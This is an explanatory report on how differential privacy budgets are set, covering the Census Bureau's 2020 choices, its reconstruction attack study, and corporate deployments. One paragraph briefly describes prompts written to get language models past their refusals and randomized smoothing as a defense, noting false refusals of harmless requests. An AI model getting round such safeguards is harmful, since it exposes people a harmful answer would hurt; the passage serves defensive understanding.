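# Choosing and explaining noise levels in language model safeguards: lessons from differential privacy

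## How added noise protects, and what a privacy budget measures

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member. An organisation that follows it adds random noise to its figures before releasing them. The privacy budget, a number written ε (epsilon), sets how much noise it adds. Technology companies and statistical agencies use the method, including the US Census Bureau, which had to choose a budget for its 2020 census.

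The mathematics does not determine the value of ε. A smaller ε means more noise, which gives stronger protection but less accurate statistics. Someone has to choose a value and defend it to the people it disadvantages. These may be demographers, map drawers, local planners and others who use the published statistics, or the people in the data, if there is too little noise to hide them. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, describe ε as "a parameter chosen by policy". Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, still find no standard way to choose it.

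### How exact counts give a person away

A total over thousands of people can expose one of them. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers, with a story about two professors who can see their university's financial aid records. In March, one publishes an article reporting that 202 of the 3,005 freshmen come from families earning more than $350,000 a year. In April, the other, unaware of the first article, reports 201 of 3,004. A student who reads both compares the figures and infers that one freshman has left, and that this freshman's family earns more than $350,000. She asks around, learns that a student named John dropped out at the end of March, and tells her classmates. The comparison would have revealed the same thing about John's family if he had joined the class between the two articles instead.

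Removing names would not have helped, because neither professor published any. The harm came from the two numbers together, so neither professor could have spotted the problem by checking only their own.

In the primer's second version of the story, a data portal adds noise to every answer, and the professors get 204 and 199. The student can no longer tell whether the difference of five reflects a departure or only the noise. Readers still learn that roughly 200 freshmen come from rich families, which was the point of the articles.

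### The definition

Take a dataset x that includes John and a dataset x′ that is identical except that John is missing. Let M be a randomized computation, such as "count the rich families and add noise". M is differentially private with budget ε if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. In words: whatever comes out, it was almost as likely to come out without John's data. How much work "almost" does depends on ε. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by about 11%, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 4 by a factor of 55. At ε = 0 they must be equal for everybody, so the output cannot depend on the data at all and is useless.

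The definition covers only what John's own data adds. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, who smokes. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, an observer who knows she smokes will conclude that she is at risk, whether or not she took part. Differential privacy does not prevent such inferences, and preventing them would leave the study with no findings.

Many systems use a looser version that adds a small allowance, δ (delta), to the right-hand side:

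Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Even a small allowance δ can permit some people's records to be published in full. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US standards institute NIST finalised in 2025, describes a procedure that picks one person out of n at random and publishes that person's record with no noise. This procedure satisfies the looser definition once δ exceeds 1/n. So δ has to be far below 1/n, and a value that is safe for a freshman class may be much too large for a country. With δ = 0.00001, a procedure could publish each record in full with probability 0.00001, which would expose about 3,000 people in a population of 300 million.

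The inequality compares datasets that differ by one unit, called the unit of protection. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) lists the usual choices as a person, a household, a single event, or everything one user did in a day. Near and Darais consider this choice in many ways more important than ε. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single sale, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought 610 lattes or 611. It need not hide whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because the limit loosens with every sale that separates the two possibilities. At ε = 1 per sale, the probability of an output may differ by a factor of e^170 between datasets 170 sales apart, which is too large to be a practical limit. A daily unit also protects habits poorly, since it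 can hide one day's taxi trips but still let the data reveal a person's home address.

Even "one person" is ambiguous. Dwork and colleagues add or remove a person's record, while other researchers replace one record with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee of ε under the first definition may be only a weaker guarantee of 2ε under the second. Two organisations that both report ε = 1 can therefore be offering different levels of protection.

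### One count at three budgets

For a simple count, the standard method adds a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. Its density at y is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|y|), which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. Each step of one away from zero makes a value e^ε times less likely, which is enough to prove the guarantee. Suppose the portal publishes 204. If John is in the data, the true count is 202 and the noise was +2. If he is not, the true count is 201 and the noise was +3, which is e^ε times less likely. The ratio is the same for any published value above 202, reverses for values below 201, and is closer to 1 in between, so it always stays within the limit.

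The argument depends on John changing the count by at most one. One billionaire could greatly change a total of incomes, so the noise would have to grow to match the largest change any one person could cause.

The average size of the error is 1/ε, and 95% of draws fall within about 3/ε of the truth. The last two columns below give the highest probability an observer could assign to a suspicion about John after seeing the published count, if they started at 50% or at 1%.

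| ε | Average error | 95% of errors within | Ceiling on belief, starting at 50% | Ceiling on belief, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 98% | 36% |

The error columns do not depend on how many people are in the data. An average error of 2 is about 1% of a count of 202 but half of a count of 4, so the noise does the most harm to studies of small places or small minorities. As a rule of thumb, Nissim and colleagues expect almost nothing useful from a dataset of 1/ε records or fewer.

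The belief columns come from Bayes' rule. Seeing the output can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε, so someone who starts at one to one can reach at most e^ε to one, a probability of e^ε/(e^ε + 1). *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for an attacker trying to tell whether a person's record is in the data. With Laplace noise, the observer often reaches this maximum. If John is in the data, half of all noisy outputs are 202 or above, and each of these multiplies the observer's odds by the full e^ε.

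An ε of 4 is a weak guarantee. NIST mentions software vendors who may promise that nobody can re-identify a person in the data, and a ceiling of 98% falls far short of that. But the ceiling assumes an observer who knows everything except the one fact in question, and real attackers usually know much less. Swanberg and colleagues note that when developers train models with this kind of noise, the best attempts to reconstruct training records have failed at budgets anywhere from a hundred to a billion. They also warn against relying on this, since a better attack may succeed. Near and Darais treat ε of 1 or below as the conservative choice, but acknowledge that many deployments run between 1 and 20 and that some of those may still protect people reasonably well.

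Whoever sets ε therefore has a wide range to choose from and little guidance. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) argues that the difficulty lies in estimating privacy risk in context, which any rigorous method must do, and not in the definition of differential privacy. That seems right, but an official still has to choose a value. Pathiraja and Reiter propose that the official first decide how high an adversary's odds of learning something sensitive may go, and then convert that limit into ε. Defending the limit is harder than converting it, which takes one line for the simple case in the table. If a 1% suspicion may rise to no more than 5%, the odds may grow 5.2-fold, and the natural logarithm of 5.2 gives ε ≈ 1.65.

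### Why the losses add up

Suppose the university releases the count twice, each time with fresh noise at ε = 0.5. The probability of seeing a particular pair of answers is the product of their separate probabilities, so the factors multiply to e^0.5 × e^0.5 = e^1. Together, the two releases give the same protection as one release at ε = 1, and an observer who started at even odds can now reach at most 73% certainty, up from 62%. The rule that privacy losses from several releases about the same data add up is called composition.

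No cleverer way of adding noise solves the problem, because an observer can average the answers. The average of a hundred noisy answers at ε = 1 each is typically off by only about a tenth of a student, so the noise no longer protects anyone. The total privacy budget reflects this, since the hundred ε values add up to 100.

The total is called a budget because an organisation fixes it, uses part of it on each release and stops when nothing remains. Ten analyses at 0.1 use up a budget of 1. Dwork and colleagues prove that the total holds even when an analyst picks each question after seeing the earlier answers, provided the data holder stops answering before the sum passes the limit. Adding the losses gives a cautious upper bound, and statisticians have tighter methods for long series of releases. Rounding the published numbers, or doing anything else to them without going back to the original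 data, uses no more of the budget.

A privacy budget covers only the releases its owner controls. If two hospitals each publish at ε, a patient who has attended both is protected only at 2ε, even if neither hospital knows about the other. Adding noise to one table also does not restore the privacy lost when the same office publishes an exact table from the same records.

### Who adds the noise

The discussion so far assumes the central model, in which a trusted party holds the true records and adds noise to whatever it releases. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so nobody collects the true answers.

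The simplest local method predates the theory, and social scientists have long used it to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each respondent answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = 1, respondents tell the truth 73% of the time. A "yes" from any one person proves little, but the analyst can correct the total because the rate of lying is known.

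This method is less accurate than the central model because all 3,005 students add their own noise, whereas the central model adds one draw for the whole class. For the freshman count at ε = 1, the standard deviation of the error is about 53 students, against 1.4 in the central model. An estimate of 202, give or take 53, is not much use. Because the error grows only with the square root of the number of people, the method suits organisations with millions of users. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) identifies Google's collection of usage data from its Chrome browser as the first widespread case. The method also protects users from the collector itself. In the central model the true records still sit on a server, and ε offers no protection if a thief copies them.

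Some defenses for language models also use noise, but against a different kind of attacker, one who writes a prompt to get a model to answer a request its developer wants it to refuse. Such a prompt may stop working if its wording changes, so the operator makes many copies of each incoming prompt, randomly changes or hides some characters or words in each copy, pays to run the model on all of them, and goes with the majority answer. Researchers call this randomized smoothing, and for some versions they can issue a certificate, which is a proof of how far an attacker can alter the input without changing the majority answer. The noise protects the operator and anyone a harmful answer would hurt, whereas noise in published statistics protects the people in the dataset and leaves data users with less accurate figures. Much of the burden of a model defense falls on ordinary users, because the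 operator alters their prompts too and they may get a worse answer or a false refusal, in which the safeguard blocks a harmless request.

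## How the US Census Bureau set its 2020 privacy budget

The US Census Bureau must publish figures detailed enough for states to redraw their voting districts, but federal law forbids it to reveal anyone's individual answers. To meet both requirements for the 2020 census, it set ε in stages between 2019 and 2023. The total ε was 6 in the first test files, 19.61 in the file for redrawing districts, and 53 once a second large set of tables came out.

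### The experiment that ended record swapping

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on record swapping to protect privacy. Before producing its tables, it exchanged some households' records between areas, so that an unusual household in a table might live somewhere else. The Bureau treated the swapped 2010 file as confidential. The file had a record for each of 308,745,538 people, and outsiders could get only a 10% sample, which identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But the Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the same file. Most of the tables gave figures for individual census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, where sometimes only one person lives.

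Between 2016 and 2018, Bureau researchers tried to reconstruct individual records from the published 2010 census tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the work in full. Each published count limits the possible lists of a block's residents. If the tables show three women and one Hispanic resident, a correct list must show the same, and with enough overlapping tables, few lists fit. The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to compute, for each block, a list of residents by sex, age, race and ethnicity that fitted the counts. They then matched these records by block, sex and age to commercial data that included names, which let them attach a race and ethnicity to a name.

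The Bureau first estimated that this attack worked for 17% of the population, according to *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by a National Academies expert panel. The estimate rose to 58%, or about 179 million people, if the attacker's list of names was as accurate as the Bureau's own records.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that choosing a different one would give different answers about the same people. Abowd, Adams and colleagues rule this out for 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, where an attacker can verify from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record matches the swapped file, with ages grouped into 38 bands. The objection still applies to the remaining blocks.

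The demographer Steven Ruggles and others argued that the method did no better than guessing, since anybody can guess a resident's race in a block where nearly everyone is white. To address this objection, the researchers looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their block, because guessing that combination is always wrong for them. Within the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer the answers of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. That is about 1% of the population, far below 17%, but it is better evidence because these people most needed the protection of swapping.

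The Bureau had committed to differential privacy well before this account appeared. It told its scientific advisers in 2017 that it planned to use the method and announced the change in December 2018. Two months later its deputy director, Ron Jarmin, still described the accuracy of the reconstructed data as limited. The National Academies panel criticised the Bureau for switching so late, without first trying the method in a census and without a fallback. The panel also noted that nobody outside the Bureau is known to have identified anyone from the swapped tables.

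### Who decided, and by what rule

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, was responsible for choosing ε. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), the Bureau's goal was the lowest ε that would support the legitimate needs of data users. This rule sets a minimum for accuracy but no upper limit on ε, so ε goes up whenever users can show that they need more accurate figures. Pathiraja and Reiter's method, by contrast, starts from a limit on risk.

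| Date | File | Persons | Housing units | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First demonstration file | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| September 2020 | Demonstration file | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 | Demonstration file | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| June 2021 | Settings for the redistricting file | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |
| May 2023 | Redistricting file plus the second set of tables | – | – | 53 |

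The Bureau made its demonstration files by running its new software on 2010 data, so that users could compare the results with figures they already had. It kept the persons budget at 4.0 through 2020 so that any change in accuracy would come from better software. The U.S. Census Bureau's 2021 newsletter *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* describes those files as deliberately tuned to privacy. It also lists a housing budget of 0.5 for all the files, but the 2019 memorandum set 2.0 for the first one.

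The Bureau arrived at the much larger budget of April 2021 by searching for the smallest one that would meet an accuracy target. Map drawers have to comply with the Voting Rights Act, and compliance can depend on whether a minority makes up most of a district. The Bureau therefore looked at the largest racial or ethnic group in each area of at least 500 people. The group's published share of the population had to be within five percentage points of its true share at least 95% of the time. In a town of 600 where half the residents are Hispanic, the published Hispanic share should almost always fall between 45% and 55%.

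The Bureau's team ran the software more than 600 times to find a suitable budget. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team used 2010 data because settings tuned on the 2020 answers would have leaked information about those answers. Working down from the nation to the block, the team looked for the smallest budget at each geographic level that met the accuracy target when all the other levels had an unlimited budget. It then combined the levels, starting from the top, and raised their budgets in proportion until the combination also met the target.

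The April settings already met the redistricting target, so the further increase to 19.61 served other purposes. After 48 detailed comments on the April file, the committee met for a total of four and a half hours between 3 and 8 June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) lists users' requests, including better figures for towns, tribal areas, race and ethnicity, and occupied housing. The committee granted much of this but refused a request for nearly perfect block counts, which the Bureau thought would leave it without a working protection system.

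The second set of tables, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, covers subjects such as age, household type and home ownership. The combined budget for this file and the redistricting file was an ε of about 40 in a March 2022 demonstration and 53 in the final version. The Bureau also used an ε of 3 for statistics on the quality of the count in each county and tract, which the panel found too noisy to use. Further files with detailed race and household tables use other algorithms, and any privacy loss from them is additional. The Bureau never set a total budget for the whole census, although in theory it should have.

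### How the TopDown Algorithm spends the budget

The redistricting file needs a count for every combination of race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of residence in each block. With 2,016 combinations and 5.9 million blocks, that is nearly 12 billion counts for about 330 million people, so most of the true counts are zero.

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues show that adding noise separately to the totals at each geographic level gives more accurate totals for large areas than the simplest approach, which is to add noise to every block and sum the blocks to get towns, counties and states. If each block's population has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the errors accumulate over 5.9 million blocks to a standard deviation of about 2,400 for the country. Splitting the same budget equally among six geographic levels gives every total, including the national one, a standard deviation of about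 2.4.

The TopDown Algorithm takes noisy counts at six geographic levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. Each person is counted at every level, so the privacy losses at the six levels add up, but losses in separate blocks do not because each person lives in only one block.

The Bureau measured the budget in another unit, ρ (rho), because its noise followed a bell curve instead of the Laplace distribution in the freshman example. As with ε, a larger ρ means less noise, and the values for separate releases add up. A table given r of the budget has noise with a standard deviation of about 1/√r in each cell, so four times the budget halves the noise. The persons budget was ρ = 1.05 in April 2021 and ρ = 2.56 in the final file, divided as follows.

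| Level | ρ in April 2021 | ρ in the final file |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| State | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| County | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Tract | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Block group | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Block | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The total privacy budget more than doubled, but the amount for blocks fell to a fifth of its earlier level. Reports that ε rose from 12.2 to 19.61 do not show this change. The Bureau made the figures for larger areas more accurate while adding more noise to those that could reveal which block a person lived in.

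The algorithm then divides each level's budget among tables. At county level, 76% goes to total population, so the noise in that count has a standard deviation of about 2.2 people. At block level, 96% goes to the full table of 2,016 combinations, and the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of about 3.2. In a block of 20 people, that is far larger than almost any cell's true count. State totals have no noise, so most of the state-level budget goes to the populations of tribal areas and of the rest of each state that contains them.

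The Bureau published three kinds of figures exactly: the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico; the number of housing units in each block; and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories, in each block. The Constitution requires the state totals for dividing up seats in the House of Representatives. The Bureau already shares address counts with local governments, so it treated those as public. In 2017 it also planned to publish exact block populations, but it dropped the plan because exact counts made the noise harder to apply and weakened the privacy guarantee. Publishing a count exactly makes the privacy loss for that count infinite. The Bureau's figure of 19.61 does not include the loss from these exact counts.

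After adding noise, the software turns the noisy counts into a list of imaginary people, with one record for each person counted, and makes the published tables from that list. Because each record represents one whole person, the counts must be whole numbers of zero or more. The software starts with the nation and finds the table of such numbers that best fits the noisy counts. It keeps that table unchanged, finds state tables that add up to it, and continues down to census blocks.

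This last step, called post-processing, does not weaken the privacy protection, but it biases the counts. The noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, but published counts cannot be negative, so any error in an empty block's count adds people. The total for the surrounding area is already fixed, so those people must be subtracted from fuller blocks. When the Bureau ran the final settings on 2010 data, empty blocks gained 2.7 people on average, and blocks of 1,000 or more typically lost 26. The most racially mixed fifth of block groups lost about three people each on average, while the least mixed fifth gained almost two.

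For most purposes, these errors are small compared with the census's own errors. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues put the algorithm's average error at 1.75 people per county, compared with 964 from people the census missed or counted twice. For blocks, the two averages are about equal, at 4.8 and 5.4 people respectively. Raising ρ by 10% cut the algorithm's errors by only about 3%, so a slightly larger budget would not have helped much.

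### What an ε of 19.61 permits

Under the definition of differential privacy without δ, a guarantee with an ε of 19.61 would rule out almost nothing, because the published file could multiply an observer's odds by as much as e^19.61, or about 330 million. An observer who gave a suspicion a one-in-a-million chance of being true could end up 99.7% sure of it.

But the Bureau's guarantee also needs a δ, set at one in ten billion, because its noise follows a bell curve. A bell curve falls more and more steeply, unlike the Laplace distribution, so the factor between neighbouring values keeps growing in the tails and no finite ε covers every outcome. The Bureau therefore used zero-concentrated differential privacy, in which ρ limits the whole distribution of the privacy loss, including how often large losses can occur. To report an ε, it had to choose a δ and convert from ρ. Abowd, Ashmead and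 colleagues treat δ as an upper bound on the chance that the stated ε fails to hold, so an ε of 19.61 describes an extremely rare outcome.

The value of ε depends heavily on the choice of δ. Under the tightest standard formula, the file's combined ρ of 2.63 converts to an ε of about 17.4 at the Bureau's δ and about 13.8 at a δ of one in a million, with the same noise. The Bureau's figure is higher than 17.4 because it converted the persons and housing budgets separately and added the results, to keep the total comparable with earlier files. Adding separately converted values also overstates the privacy loss when a budget covers many tables. If the Bureau had divided the persons budget equally among its 65 sets of counts, converted each share to ε and added the results, the total would have been over 100.

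Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, interpret the file's guarantee in two ways: by what an attacker could come to believe, and by how often an attacker's test could succeed. Readers can calculate the first for particular secrets from the published allocations. If the noise follows a bell curve, the attacker's odds on a true suspicion are multiplied by a factor whose logarithm also follows a bell curve, with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. Here ρ includes only the budget for tables that the secret would change. If the secret is which of two blocks in the same block group someone lives in, the tables for block groups and larger areas are the same either way, so only the 0.10 allocated to blocks counts.

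The table below assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's answers, sees all the noisy counts, and starts out 50% sure of a suspicion that is true.

| What the attacker does not know | Relevant ρ | Typical belief afterwards | Belief reached or passed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two blocks in one block group | 0.10 | 53% | 70% |
| Which of two race categories | 1.01 | 73% | 97% |
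| Which of two completely different records | 2.56 | 93% | 99.8% |

The Bureau had good reason to say that real protection was greater than a privacy budget of 19.61 suggests. A person's block is well hidden. Race usually has moderate protection, but it has little in unlucky cases. An attacker choosing between two possible records for a person will usually succeed if the records differ in everything, including the state. However, an attacker who knows so little about that person is unlikely to know the answers of everyone else in the country. These figures leave out the exact counts and the 2023 tables, which weaken the protection further.

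Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. They consider an attacker who must decide which of two datasets produced the file and can tolerate only a certain rate of false alarms. They calculate the highest success rate that the Bureau's ρ allows, then find the ε that would give the same limit in the definition without δ. This ε is 4.25 if the attacker accepts false alarms 1% of the time, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. At the 1% level, the attacker could detect a true case at most about 70% of the time, whereas the published ε and δ, taken alone, would allow a success rate close to 100%.

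An ε between 3 and 4 gives a much stronger guarantee than 19.61, but still a weak one. An attacker who accepts false alarms 5% of the time could detect a true case up to about 95% of the time. These are upper limits, and real attackers know less than the attacker assumed here.

Ruggles and other critics see such a high ε as evidence that the system protects little. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) supports this view by showing how quickly e^ε grows and noting that the inventors of differential privacy always wanted ε to be small. It quotes one of them, Frank McSherry, who said of an Apple system with an ε of 14 per day that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee". The argument relies on treating e^ε as the typical loss, which is wrong for this kind of noise. Some of the census budgets the paper gives also differ from the Bureau's own, but this does not affect the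 argument. The critics have a stronger case about the process. The Bureau raised ε from 6 to 19.61 and then to 53 as users asked for more accuracy, and never said what value would have been too high.

The National Academies panel also had doubts. It concluded that it was "not clear" that such high budgets "provide much actual protection", and observed that the Bureau had raised them to levels that people had previously believed to be disclosive. The panel had trouble interpreting the 19.61 figure too. An early version of its report used the figure to draw a conclusion about how much the odds could change, but the National Academies removed that conclusion after the report's release.

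Abowd, Adams and colleagues report that the 2020 system defeats attacks based on reconstruction. They also tried stronger swapping and withholding small counts, and found that these either failed to protect people or damaged the redistricting data too much. The panel cites another Bureau comparison, in which the attacker had the Bureau's own confidential records to match against. The new system still reduced successful matches, though not to a negligible level. Both results support the claim that the noise gives useful protection at this budget, but neither covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. A mathematical guarantee is meant to cover those attacks, and the limits that follow from ρ are only modest.

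## How companies and other agencies set their privacy budgets

The companies and agencies compared below all report a smaller ε than the Census Bureau's 19.61. But the Bureau's figure covers everything a person's census record contributes to one file, while a company's figure often covers a single day, or a single message from a phone, before the budget resets.

Apple and Microsoft use the local model, so each user's device adds the noise. Apple collects the emoji and new words people type. Microsoft collects the number of seconds people spend in each Windows app. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes Microsoft's method.

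The other institutions hold the true records and add the noise themselves. Google's mobility reports showed health authorities how people's movements changed during the Covid-19 pandemic, and *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) gives the noise levels. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023) describes the Wikimedia Foundation's published counts of how often people in each country view each Wikipedia page. Hod and Canetti helped design a file of births published by Israel's Ministry of Health, which they describe in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024). Google also added noise while training a language model, and its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states the budget.

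All the figures in the table except Apple's come from these documents. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked out Apple's figures from its software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. Apple had published no figures at the time.

| Deployment | Unit of protection | Budget renews | ε | δ | Reason given for ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Macs in 2017 | One emoji, word or search | Daily | 1 or 2 per item, up to 6 a day | None stated | None |
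| Microsoft, Windows app use | One device's report | Every 6 hours, with reused noise | 1.672 for all apps | 0 | None |
| Google mobility reports | One user's data for one day | Daily | 2.64 | 0 | None |
| Wikimedia, since February 2023 | One device's page views in one day | Daily | 1 | 0.0000001 | Experts consider it conservative |
| Wikimedia, 2017 to 2023 | 30 page views in one day | Daily | 1 | 0 | Experts consider it conservative |
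| Israel's birth registry, 2014 births | One birth | Never (single release) | 9.98 | 0 | Accuracy tests, with a ceiling of 10 |
| Google's VaultGemma | 1,024 tokens of training text | Never (single training run) | 2 | 0.00000000011 | None |

Google's ε of 2.64 is the sum of three figures. A visit to a park counts towards a county, a state and a country total, at ε values of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.11, or 0.44 altogether. Google counts at most four such visits per person per day at each level, for a total of 1.76. Hours spent at home and attendance at work add 0.44 each. Google did not explain these values, but it did withhold any percentage change that had a 5% or greater chance of being wrong by more than ten percentage points. Unlike the Census Bureau, Google kept ε fixed and dropped the figures that were too noisy.

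Wikimedia's older data shows how the available records can determine the unit of protection. The foundation does not track its readers, and after 90 days it keeps only hourly totals, so it could not limit how much one person had contributed. It therefore protected 30 page views a day at ε = 1, which means somebody who viewed 90 pages in a day has a guarantee of ε = 3. For data from before February 2017, the unit is 300 views because the logs counted a new view each time an editor refreshed a preview.

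### Apple's daily allowance

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use differential privacy and promised to protect users' data even from Apple itself, but it did not say what ε would be. Tang and colleagues decompiled the relevant part of macOS, traced the code as it ran and read the database where the code stored its noisy records. They also edited the configuration files to check that each setting did what its name suggested.

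They found that when a user typed an emoji or an unfamiliar word, the Mac added noise and stored the result. Every 18 hours, a program picked some stored records to send to Apple and subtracted one from the user's balance for each record it picked. Another program added to the balances once a day. Because the balance counted records rather than ε, a new word reduced it by one, just as an emoji did, although the word's ε was 2 and the emoji's was 1.

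The settings allowed two new words a day at ε = 2 each, one emoji and one search at ε = 1 each, and ten links to content inside apps at ε = 1 each, for a total of ε = 16 a day. Macs did not yet collect the links, so their actual maximum was 6. iPhones collected the links but sent only one new word a day, so their maximum was 14.

Any unused allowance carried over to later days. In Tang and colleagues' example, a user types no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The device sends ten records on the first day and ten on the next, so the privacy loss is 10 on each day instead of the usual 1.

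Apple set no limit on the total privacy loss over time. A Mac that used its full daily allowance would reach a total ε of 2,190 after a year, and an iPhone would reach 5,110. Apple could also raise the allowance without telling anyone. In a test version of iOS 11, the researchers found that the daily maximum ε had risen by at least 29, partly because phones had begun reporting which websites people visited.

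Apple briefly defended its budget in public at its 2016 developer conference, saying that it limited the number of submissions in a given period, attached no identifiers to them and periodically deleted them from its servers. Without identifiers, Apple cannot tell which answers came from the same phone, so it cannot average a person's answers. But users have to trust Apple not to link them, and the local model is supposed to make such trust unnecessary. Tang and colleagues did not settle how much protection the lack of identifiers adds. They also found that the reports revealed which features and languages a person used. They asked Apple to publish its settings and to let users adjust the rate of privacy loss.

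### Why 2 a day is not 2 for good

Suppose a phone reports whether its owner uses a particular dating app, and the true answer is the same every day. At ε = 2, each report is correct 88% of the time, so an observer who relies on a single report will be wrong 12% of the time. If the phone reports every day for 30 days with fresh noise, the observer can take the majority answer, which is wrong about once in five million cases.

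Composition leads to the same conclusion, because thirty releases at ε = 2 add up to a total ε of 60, and a factor of e^60 is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Keeping the month's total at 2 would require an ε of about 0.067 for each daily answer, and the phone would then report the true answer only 52% of the time.

The daily guarantee still protects a fact about a single day, such as whether the owner opened the app on 12 March, but it does not protect a lasting fact, such as a belief or an illness.

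Microsoft avoids the averaging problem by reusing noise. Each device rounds its owner's app use to one of a few values, draws one noisy answer for each value in advance, and bases its report on that stored answer whenever the value recurs. A collector who averages a year of reports therefore recovers only the stored noisy answer. Ding and colleagues tested this on 3 million users over 31 days. For each of two apps, more than 2 million users stayed at a single rounded value throughout. Users whose rounded value never changes keep a guarantee of ε = 1 however long the collection lasts.

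People whose habits change get less protection, because a change in the stored answer reveals to the collector that their behaviour has changed. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this violates differential privacy. Microsoft's devices therefore flip each stored answer 20% of the time before sending it, which hides the exact moment of a change. Between 1% and 5% of users had patterns so irregular that at most one other person shared them. Ding and colleagues report an ε of 0.686 for a single report on one app after the extra flipping, but their formula gives 0.57, so the published figure appears to overstate the loss slightly.

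Wikimedia uses a small daily budget and bell-curve noise, which makes the total ε grow more slowly than the sum of the daily values. It sets ρ, the unit the Census Bureau used, at 0.015 a day. A standard formula converts this to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)), which gives 1.0 for one day at Wikimedia's δ. Over 30 days, ρ reaches 0.45 and ε is 5.8, compared with 30 if the daily values were added. Over a year, ε is about 24, compared with 365. That is still a weak formal guarantee, and it covers a single device rather than all the reading a person does on a phone and a laptop. Adeleye and colleagues acknowledge that a reader's long-term habits could show up in the data. Wikimedia also removes low counts and leaves out countries that it considers dangerous for journalists or internet freedom.

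LinkedIn gives each customer a separate privacy budget. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that tells marketers which articles different groups of members read. Once an analyst has used up the budget, the service refuses further queries. LinkedIn justifies refreshing the budgets on the grounds that it keeps the data for only 30 days, but a member who reads about the same illness every month is exposed again in each new batch of data. LinkedIn also assumes that analysts do not collude. If two of them pool their answers, the privacy losses add up.

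### Israel's birth registry: accuracy first

For the Israeli release, Hod and Canetti started from what users needed. They worked with epidemiologists and data officials at the Ministry of Health, and with outside medical researchers. The file covers 165,915 births of single babies in 2014. It gives the month of each birth, the baby's sex and weight, the week of pregnancy, and the mother's age and number of births so far.

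The ministry's staff rejected the first proposal, a set of noisy tables, because they wanted a file with one row per birth. The designers then suggested training a statistical model on the real records, with noise, and using it to generate imaginary births. The staff rejected this too, because medical researchers distrusted synthetic data and the public might think the government was hiding something. A new test called faithfulness changed their minds. It pairs every published row with a different real row and requires at least 95% of the pairs to be similar. Two data officials also insisted that no row be unique, although differential privacy does not require this.

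The final list had eight tests. Each compares the published file with the real data, so each uses some of the privacy budget, and its published result contains noise.

| Test | Limit | Result | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any table of counts, as a share of all births | 1% | 0.44% | 0.01 |
| Largest ratio between real and published counts in one column | 1.4 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| Error in average number of births per mother | 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
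| Error in average birth weight | 100 g | 29 g | 0.17 |
| Error in average week of pregnancy | 1 week | 0.06 weeks | 0.02 |
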